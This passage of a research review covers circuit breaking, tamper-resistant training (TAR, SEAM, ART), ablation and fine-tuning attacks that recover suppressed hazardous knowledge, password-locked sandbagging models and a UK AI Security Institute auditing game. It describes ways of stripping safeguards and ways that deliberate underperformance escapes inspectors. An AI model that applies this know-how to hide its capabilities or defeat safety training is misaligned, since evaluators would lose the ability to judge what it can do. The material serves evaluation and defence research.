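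In several of Zou and colleagues' examples, the norm of the activations in the later layers rose sharply when the circuit breaker took effect, although the models were not trained to do this. They propose using such changes to detect when a circuit breaker has taken effect. An inspector with access to activations could look for the same increase. But the evidence comes from a few prompts on two models, and other kinds of damage to a model might cause a similar increase.

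Incoherent output is also the developer's choice. Zou and colleagues mention that rerouting could instead send harmful activations towards refusal or the end-of-sequence token, but they left this for future work. Sending them towards refusal would make the block visible, but it might also create a target for ablation.

They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it writes and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects harm. On five of the tests, the better of two probes cut Llama-3's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. For Mistral, the probe cut the rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, and rerouting cut it to 11.2%. The attacks did not try to fool the probe, so these results may overstate how well it works. A probe is also separate from the model, so a developer could switch it off for an inspection without retraining.

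### Does rerouting remove the knowledge?

Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but they don't say that circuit breakers remove its knowledge. They describe the model's output in the Mistral example as turning to gibberish before it reveals any harmful knowledge, which implies that the model still had some. As with ReFAT and DeepRefusal, the general benchmarks can't show whether harmful knowledge remains.

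*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines true forgetting as the model behaving as if it had never trained on the material. It contrasts this with suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the weights but no longer appears under ordinary prompting. Conversation alone can undo much of rerouting's effect. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) got harmful content from the released rerouted Llama-3 model in 54.2% of automated multi-turn trials without changing its weights.

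That figure comes from an automatic scorer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scorer did not always match their own criteria, and content that looks harmful may be incorrect. Questions with known answers give better evidence. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used rerouting to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

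| Condition | WMDP-Bio accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After rerouting | 26% |
| Rerouted, best of five prompt attacks | 28% |
| Rerouted, best of six attacks on activations or weights | 66% |

The rerouted model scored 61% on MMLU, compared with 64% for the original and 25% for guessing. An inspector who could only send prompts would have concluded that the model was generally capable but knew almost nothing about dangerous biology, and five different attacks would have seemed to confirm this.

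The return to 66% is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. However, the most effective attacks in this study generally involved further training, some of it on biology papers, and the model might have learnt the answers from those papers. This is unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points, because the training used at most 128 examples.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) largely closes the loophole. The researchers filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models come close to the survey's standard because they were trained on little of the material. The researchers also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. They then trained both kinds of model further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not selected for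 biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and that model's biology score rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If the models had learned the missing biology from WikiText, the filtered models should have improved too, so circuit breaking must have left most of that knowledge in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a test that needs no retraining. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, but filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly even then. Lack of knowledge can't explain a failure to find an answer in the passage, so an inspector could use such open-book questions to detect that something is blocking the model from using information on the subject. The test doesn't show whether the model has knowledge of its own behind the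 block, since the blocked models had also been filtered and lacked most of that knowledge.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading out knowledge that a model does not reveal. It classes circuit breaking as concealment and reports that the method can still read the knowledge. It counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger brings it back, and as erased if none does, even when a little further training would restore it. By that rule, the released chat model counts as a case of concealment, because conversation alone can draw harmful answers from it. Che and colleagues' biology model would count as erased, because no prompt attack got it above 28%, even though it went back to 66% once they could alter the model itself. For an inspector, "erased" in this sense may mean only that prompts did not bring the capability back.

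The evidence that rerouting blocks knowledge without removing it is fairly strong, but much of it is indirect. Both biology experiments used models that the researchers had rerouted themselves on biology texts, while Zou and colleagues' released models were trained on a broad mix of harms. Multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Researchers can study the question in a more controlled way by applying circuit breaking to a password-locked model whose hidden ability they already know.

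## Tamper-resistant training and recovery by fine-tuning

When ablation produces only refusals or gibberish, an inspector who is allowed to change the weights will usually try fine-tuning elicitation. This means training the model further, often on a few correct examples, to see whether it then shows the capability. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same, so several groups have looked for safeguards that survive further training. If they succeed, inspectors will lose one of their strongest tools.

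Che and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning recovers suppressed knowledge. They used rerouting and seven other methods to suppress biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio by more than 25 points. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. An inspector can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might extract.

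Of the eight methods, only TAR held up against fine-tuning. Just one of the nine attacks on it raised the biology score by more than 10 points.

### How TAR simulates an attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). ReFAT simulates an attack during training by removing the refusal direction, while TAR simulates a fine-tuning attack. It fine-tunes the model on harmful text, then adjusts the original weights so that the model would stay safe after such fine-tuning.

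The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first pushed the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. They then ran 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training, with simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps. The quantity to minimise is:

L = λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR measures how badly the safeguard has failed after the attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. L_retain preserves ordinary behaviour by combining the usual loss for predicting harmless text with the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before this stage. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain.

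It is hard to calculate exactly how a small change to θ would affect the loss 64 steps later. As an approximation, the program computes the change that would reduce the loss at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

The obvious choice for L_TR is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, so that the attacker's training goes as badly as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learnt to make the loss explode for the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell quickly. A patient attacker would hardly have noticed. For hazardous knowledge they chose negative entropy instead:

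L_TR = Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is the probability that the attacked model gives it. Suppose there are only four possible tokens. If the model gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the loss is about −0.17. If it gives each 25%, the loss is −1.39, the lowest possible value. Training therefore favours weights that still spread probability across many tokens after fine-tuning on hazardous text. With this loss, the defence eventually held throughout the simulated attack.

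For refusal, L_TR is a preference loss that falls as the attacked model comes to favour a refusal over a harmful answer.

### How SEAM makes fine-tuning backfire

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful, so a developer can also let the harmful training succeed but ensure that it makes the model useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort fifteen defences, and calls TAR's approach anchoring and the alternative self-destruction. SEAM (Yuhui Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of self-destruction.

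SEAM uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for learning harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav give SEAM's loss as:

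L = cos(g_h, g_b) − log CE(harmful answer) + λ CE(refusal)

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens of an answer, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. The second term pushes the model away from harmful answers and the third pushes it towards refusals. The first term is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general ability.

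Suppose a toy model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and ordinary losses are g_h = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −3). Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is −24, so their cosine is −0.96. If an attacker takes a step of 0.01 against g_h, the harmful loss falls by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the ordinary loss rises by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. If the gradients were identical, both losses would fall by about 0.25.

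An inspector who fine-tunes such a model may make it fail at everything. As with the jailbreak tax, a low score on hazardous questions is then weak evidence of what the model knew before. The inspector can easily detect the damage by testing general ability before and after fine-tuning, and can start again from a fresh copy. The trap is also limited, because the gradients oppose each other at the weights the developer released, but nothing keeps them opposed once someone else starts changing those weights.

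### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP questions for each subject, where guessing scores 25%, and on unrelated MMLU subjects in the last column. It includes RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, for comparison.

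| Subject | Original | TAR | TAR, fine-tuned | RMU, fine-tuned | Unrelated subjects, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These averages over all the attacks were far better than those of any earlier method. If they held up generally, an inspector could fine-tune a TAR model dozens of times and conclude that it knew almost nothing about dangerous biology. But the model also lost 7.5 to 12.6 points on subjects unrelated to weapons.

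TAR did much less for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 model, and TAR had lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. The rerouted Llama-3 model had the highest attack success rate in this comparison, 84.8%, even though it had resisted prompts well. TAR's reputation for durability comes from its results on hiding knowledge, and the evidence that it can harden refusal was weak from the start.

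An earlier version of the work claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but the revised version claims hundreds. It also reports that protection varied when the attacker trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, or used learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

### What changes when the recipe changes

The first serious challenge came from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), who examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise is a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. They tested it with the original model, code and settings, changing only the order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs made the model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Without shuffling, they reproduced the original results. TAR's protection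 against biology questions also failed when they repeated three of the original attacks with different random seeds. Different training software, slightly altered settings or a different prompt template in the test could also overturn the original findings.

Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. An inspector should read a failed fine-tuning run the same way. If reshuffling the training examples can turn a failure into a success, one failed run is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

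How long an attacker fine-tunes a model matters as much as the method used. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences separately to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then kept fine-tuning them on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three different learning rates. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low in one model throughout, and in some runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability.

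TAR and SEAM were not among the six, so these runs do not test them directly, but Zloczower and colleagues' explanation would apply to both. The developer has to choose in advance how long an attack to prepare for, and whoever holds the weights can train for longer. TAR's simulated attacks, for example, lasted 64 steps.

### The comparison in TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, mostly with up to 8 billion parameters, against the same eight kinds of fine-tuning and one embedding attack. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which also takes into account how specific and convincing an answer is.

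All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their most effective attacks. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, including ReFAT, rerouting and TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. However, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. Some of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

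Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B and had no effect on the other two. When they limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a carefully tuned version of TAR cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defence, Booster, cut it from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Neither helped much against full-strength fine-tuning. An inspector with limited resources might therefore fail to recover harmful behaviour that a better-equipped inspector could.

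The comparison did not include SEAM. The evidence on larger models is preliminary. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, neither of which had an added defence, scored 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone did not protect them.

Without the limit on lost ability, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. An inspector who picks the fine-tuned model that complies most readily could therefore end up measuring the knowledge of one that fine-tuning has damaged.

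Che and colleagues found similar damage in TAR. After the most effective attack on its activations or weights, their best TAR model scored 36% on WMDP-Bio, while models trained with the other seven methods scored between 57% and 71%. But the TAR model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama-3, and often struggled to write fluent text. They called its resistance "unremarkable" for that reason. A model this damaged would be hard to pass off as a working product, so an inspector would at least have grounds for suspicion. A method that kept the resistance without the damage would remove that clue.

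### Ablating models that resist fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are meant to protect a model against an opponent who trains it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested them against abliteration, which involves no training. They applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated the models and asked them harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public test set.

They estimated a refusal direction at each of the model's 32 layers and removed it at three strengths, one layer at a time, which gave 96 edited models. An attack counted as a success if any of the 96 answered. They also measured the success rate of a single edit chosen using separate questions. The first three columns below show attack success rates in percent, and the last shows general knowledge before any edit.

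| Model | No attack | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13 | not given | 85 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 | 47.4 |

SEAM gave little protection against ablation, as its design would suggest. It makes a model degrade itself when fine-tuning follows the gradient towards harmful answers, and ablation doesn't follow a gradient. Ablation also lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score by only 1.5 points. This is close to an ideal result for an inspector, who can get the harmful answers with less compute than fine-tuning would take and without losing much of the model's general ability.

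TAR resisted ablation much better, but how much better is uncertain. A single edit barely worked, and 96 edits got answers to about a quarter of the questions. In a second test, Kuo and colleagues used a different automatic judge and found that ablation succeeded against TAR on 83% of questions. With the first judge, the figure was 76% on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their tables also contain conflicting figures for TAR on two other test sets, with 62% and 68% for AdvBench and 33% and 77% for HarmBench. They trained TAR with simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, so the original version might behave differently. Their TAR model had also lost 20 points on MMLU, so some of its failures to answer may have come from general damage to the model.

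Counting the best of 96 attempts suits an attacker who can recognise a useful answer. It would mislead an inspector using a multiple-choice test, because 96 independent random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one. The inspector would need to first choose one edit using other questions, as in the middle column, and then use only that edited model's answers.

### Adding resistance to ablation

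To close the gap, Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At each step, the training program makes an abliterated copy of the model. To do so, it regularly checks which layer to edit, choosing the one where removing the refusal direction makes harmful answers most likely. It then minimises:

L = −log(CE_abl(harmful answer) + ε) + 2 CE(refusal)

CE_abl is the cross-entropy in the abliterated copy, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term makes harmful answers less likely after abliteration, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. As in TAR, the program computes the first term's update on the abliterated copy and applies it to the original weights.

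ReFAT also ablates during training, but it rewards the ablated model for refusing, whereas ART only penalises harmful answers. A model could satisfy ART's first term with irrelevant or garbled text, and an inspector would then find no refusal to remove.

On the small Gemma model, ART cut ablation's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Used alone, it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Adding it to TAR lowered that rate from 13.5% to 5%.

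Kuo and colleagues then tested both kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The figures are attack success rates, in percent, as scored by the second, stricter judge.

| Defence | After fine-tuning | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
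| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART lowered the success of ablation by 34 points but did not lower that of fine-tuning. TAR lowered the success of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of ablation by 16. SEAM's figure after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because SEAM aims to make the answers worthless, and the test measured only whether they were harmful. *TamperBench* also found that fine-tuning made some defended models highly harmful, including ReFAT, which had kept the success of ablation on Llama-3-8B down to about 10%.

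Resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to ablation are thus separate properties, and a developer would have to train for both to block an inspector who can use either attack. With the best combination so far, fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of questions and ablation on 67%, each applied alone. An inspector with the weights could also fine-tune a model and then re-estimate its refusal direction, but Kuo and colleagues did not test that sequence.

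## A locked model hardened with circuit breaking

The experiments that come closest to inspecting a hardened model add circuit breaking to a password-locked model. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's hidden ability, a measurement that the studies of ReFAT and DeepRefusal lacked.

### What fine-tuning recovered in 2024

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models to find out when elicitation by fine-tuning works. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password.

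On coding and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model much less than a full solution. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But examples from a subject outside the lock unlocked little, so an inspector could not rely on harmless material to unlock a hazardous subject.

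The examples also had to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, they often performed well below their level with the password, regardless of the number of examples. This would be a problem for an inspector testing for abilities beyond those of the available experts.

An inspector who has no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct attempts. This recovered most of the coding ability, but it was less reliable than fine-tuning on good examples because the model must sometimes succeed before it can be rewarded. The model locked to imitate a very weak mathematician rarely succeeded, and it improved much less.

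Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to model a developer who deliberately hides capabilities from auditors. They noted that such a developer might also add defences against fine-tuning.

### Adding circuit breaking

Researchers harden a password-locked model by applying circuit breaking, so that its activations also change whenever the password is missing. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues at Dartmouth College tried to elicit the hidden ability from two such models, and ran the same tests on models with the password lock but no circuit breaking. Hofstätter and colleagues had made the two hardened models for a 2025 study from the base version of Mistral, which has learnt only to continue text, and the instruct version, which has also learnt to follow instructions.

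Five-shot prompting puts five correctly answered questions before the new one. A prefilled response starts the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct option. Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. The table below gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the last four rows averaged over five trials.

| Method | Base, lock only | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, lock only | Instruct, circuit-broken |
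|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled response | 57.03 | 60.81 | 50.27 | 25.41 |
| Five-shot prompting | 57.84 | 26.76 | 51.35 | 28.11 |
| Noise injection | 15.62 | 0.00 | 15.51 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, low-rank adapter | 39.24 | 55.19 | 21.46 | 33.95 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.16 | 58.43 | 17.78 | 29.41 |
| Attention-head method | 52.27 | 57.08 | 51.62 | 39.19 |

The attention-head method is the Dartmouth team's own. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the output of every head on the same questions while the model answered honestly and while it underperformed, and measured how closely each pair of heads varied together. They treated the most closely related 25% of pairs as linked, and sorted the heads into groups with many links inside them. In four larger models that they had prompted to underperform,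 heads had fewer links within their groups during underperformance. The researchers therefore picked the heads that lost the most links, switched them off at the last token of the prompt, and trained a small replacement on correct examples:

z' = g z + u(v·z)

Here z is the head's original output, and training sets the number g and the vectors u and v. Both g and u start at zero, so the head is initially switched off and training restores only what helps.

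An inspector doesn't have the password that would produce honest answers for comparison, so the researchers used the locked model with a prefilled response instead. This was a poor substitute in the circuit-broken instruct model, where prefilling scored 25.41%, but the method still reached 39.19%. Most of that came from switching off the heads, which scored 36.76% without any training. The choice of heads mattered a great deal, since the same number chosen by how much their activations changed scored only 4.32%.

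### What the scores can and cannot show

A score after elicitation means little without the scores the model gets with and without its password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, who built circuit-broken locks of their own, measure recovery as a share of the gap between the two:

R = (S − L) / (P − L)

S is accuracy after the elicitation attempt, L is accuracy while locked and P is accuracy with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues report neither L nor P for the Mistral models. Full fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken base model to about 58%. Suppose that model scored 25% when locked. Fine-tuning then recovered 92% (33/36) of the hidden ability if the model scores 61% with the password, but only 51% (33/65) if it scores 90%.

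The chance level is probably about 25%. The study doesn't name the benchmark behind these scores, but the three it uses elsewhere are multiple-choice tests that normally have four options. All the scores are consistent with a test of 370 questions, on which a model that guesses would usually score between 21% and 29%.

Five-shot prompting on both circuit-broken models falls within this range, as does prefilling on the instruct model. Full fine-tuning of the instruct model averaged 29.41%, but with a standard deviation of 10.7 points across five trials, this could also be due to chance. Of the six methods, only the attention-head method clearly beat guessing on the circuit-broken instruct model. An inspector who tried only the other five would have gotten a null result.

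For the base model, the 60.81% from a prefilled response is the most informative score. Prefilling adds no knowledge and doesn't change the weights, so the model must already have been able to answer at least that many questions. Circuit breaking kept five-shot prompting from revealing this ability but didn't remove it.

It is less clear what happened to the instruct model. With the lock alone, the attention-head method reached 51.62%, over 12 points more than after circuit breaking. Circuit breaking either hid some ability from every method or damaged the model. The model's accuracy with the password would help show which.

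The scores near zero need a different explanation, because a model guessing on 370 four-option questions would almost never get all of them wrong. Hofstätter and colleagues' lock trains the model to answer incorrectly, and a model that avoids the right option every time must be able to recognise it. Alternatively, noise might have broken the model so badly that it no longer named an option. A score of 0% already gives an inspector reason to suspect something other than ignorance, but they would have to read the outputs to tell which of these happened.

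### Circuit-broken locks with known passwords

Tan and colleagues report both missing baselines for their own models, so their results show more directly what circuit breaking adds to a lock. They trained locked versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, five times for each combination of model and kind of lock, and tested them on easy, four-option school science questions.

They also tried a method similar to activation ablation. They computed a direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the password, then reset the component along it to its average with the password, much as Yu and colleagues reset the refusal component to its average on harmless prompts. The last column of the table counts the runs in which resetting the component at one layer recovered at least 70% of the gap.

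| Kind of lock | Accuracy with password | Accuracy without | Runs unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock only | 83–98% | 0–4% | 12 of 15 |
| With circuit breaking | 59–98% | 20–33% | 0 of 15 |

The models with only a password lock scored far below chance, which showed that they were avoiding the right answers. With circuit breaking added, they scored about at chance, so an inspector could no longer detect the avoidance from the score. In one run that Tan and colleagues examined closely, the circuit-broken model chose the same letter for every question. An inspector might notice that, but a model that lacks knowledge of the subject could do the same.

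Resetting the component at every layer in the upper two thirds of the model did not help either, recovering at most 9% of the gap in any circuit-broken run. This negative result is strong because the researchers used the password to find the direction, while an inspector would have to estimate it without the password. Tan and colleagues explain that an ordinary lock's signal lies mainly along one direction, which a later layer uses to determine the answer. Circuit breaking changes the whole activation at many layers, so correcting one component leaves the rest of the change in place.

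Circuit breaking also damaged some of the models. In 13 of the 15 runs, accuracy with the password was between 84% and 98%, but in the other two it was 59% and 67%. Similar damage could plausibly explain some of the Dartmouth instruct model's low scores, though these runs don't show that it occurred there.

Tan and colleagues did unlock every circuit-broken model another way. Each attention head stores numbers called keys and values for the tokens it has read, and the model uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers saved the keys and values that the password produced and inserted them while the model read a question without the password. This restored full accuracy, as expected, because the later tokens received the same information as if the password were there.

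Unexpectedly, a wrong password in the same format worked just as well. Inserting the keys and values of a text is mathematically equivalent to putting the text in the prompt, so an inspector could have unlocked these models by typing any string that looked enough like the password. The inspector would still have to guess the format, since removing only the marks around the password reduced recovery to between 60% and 70%.

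### What this suggests about hardened refusal

Circuit breaking did not make the Mistral models uniformly harder to elicit. Of the six elicitation methods, prefilling worked best on the circuit-broken base model but was among the worst on the instruct model. An inspector who relied on prefilling would have found the ability in the base model but not in the instruct model. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even one from the same family with the same kind of lock.

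In all four comparisons, fine-tuning scored higher on the circuit-broken models than on those with only a lock. For the base model, full fine-tuning scored 28% with only the lock and 58% with circuit breaking added, which suggests that the lock became easier to undo. The instruct model's rise from 18% to 29% may only mean that it went from avoiding right answers to guessing. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four correct examples in their main experiments. If they used the same number here, fine-tuning had far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed on MMLU, which could explain why the low scores on the lock-only models seem to conflict with the 2024 results. An inspector with more examples might do better on both versions.

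Noise injection had looked promising on a simpler lock. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used it to roughly triple a password-locked Mistral-7B's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions. Noise hardly improved the same model when the prompt included the password. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Niyigaba and colleagues, because they reported the best result across a range of noise strengths, whereas Niyigaba and colleagues set the strength on separate questions and averaged five trials. Even so, the Dartmouth scores of 0.00% and 0.11% show that an inspector who looks only for a rise in accuracy could clear a model with hidden capabilities.

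None of these models refused; they gave wrong answers instead. A model with hardened refusal usually shows that it is withholding an answer, which gives the inspector a reason to keep looking. The results apply more directly to cases where an intervention has bypassed the refusal and the model starts answering badly. Even then, the evidence on circuit-broken locks comes from multiple-choice tests of a few small models. These studies also did not combine a password lock with TAR or SEAM, which are designed to resist the fine-tuning that recovered the base model's answers.

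## The UK AI Security Institute's test of hidden underperformance

The researchers who tested circuit-broken locks knew which models they had locked, but a real inspector doesn't, and may also suspect a model that is simply weak. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an experiment on this problem, conducted with the research organisation FAR.AI and with advice from a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Taylor and colleagues designed it as an auditing game, in which one team prepares models, some of them sandbagging, and another team has to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team made them.

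### The teams and the rules

A red team of three or four people played an uncooperative developer. It supplied five models and chose the tests. At least one model had to be password-locked, and the password had to raise its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points. The other models had to be benign, scoring no more than five points below the public models the red team started from. The red team could give any model odd habits that would attract suspicion without affecting accuracy. It could not train the models directly against tools that read activations, though a real developer might.

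The blue team, also three or four people, played the inspectors. It received the models' weights, their test results and a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be benign. The rules barred it from comparing the five models with one another or working out which public models they came from, because an inspector usually has one model and nothing to compare it with.

To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every underperforming model and at 50% or less for every benign one, so a team that accused every model would lose. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, but that game had no benign models, so it could not measure false alarms.

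The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, expert-level science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team did not learn its first-phase results before starting the second. The last two columns give the team's overall estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

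| Model | What the red team supplied | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama-3.3-70B, underperforming on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama-3.3-70B, underperforming on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign Devstral-Small that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign Mistral-Large that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look much larger | 95% | 95% |

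The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the conditions for winning, so those probabilities are better read as verdicts than as careful estimates.

### Inspecting without training

After the first phase, the blue team reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, a couch and four chairs. Cedar answered 11, which was correct, with the password and 8 without it. Llama-3.1-8B, which really was weaker, answered 6. Nothing in Cedar's working showed that it could have done better.

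The blue team had done better in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbagging models because some of that model's programming errors looked deliberate, such as returning a table without its last row. The team also accused none of the benign models, but none of those had odd habits.

In the main game, an automated transcript-reading tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. Yew was the blue team's own reference model with 300 extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected better results from a model with 73 billion parameters, so it took Yew's weak results as a sign of sandbagging.

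Changing the prompt did not help much either. The blue team tried 16 additions to the standard instructions, including psalms and orders to do badly, reasoning that these should not improve an honest model. Some of them did, and Cedar improved less than Yew or the reference model. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking puzzles, which led the team to suspect, correctly and with 75% confidence, that it was underperforming there. But the team was also 92% confident that Oak was underperforming on the reasoning puzzles, where the password made no difference, so its one correct verdict rested partly on a mistake.

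Access to activations gave the best evidence in this phase. The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character. On Cedar, the probes gave high scores across many tests, and later checks showed that the scores fell when the prompt contained the password. The team did not trust this result enough to act on it. Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, and the probes trained on Oak failed the team's own checks. An inspector in the same position would not have been able to reliably tell the true warning about Cedar from the false ones.

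### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team looked for a question that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, reliably got right and the inspected model reliably got wrong. The team trained the inspected model on Claude's solution to that one question up to 64 times, then repeated the whole test. The table gives percentage scores for some of the models and tests. The researchers did the hacking and tic-tac-toe training, and all of the training on Yew, after the game.

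| Model and test | As delivered | With password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Cedar, science | 37 | 45 | 54 |
| Cedar, hacking | 31 | 58 | 59 |
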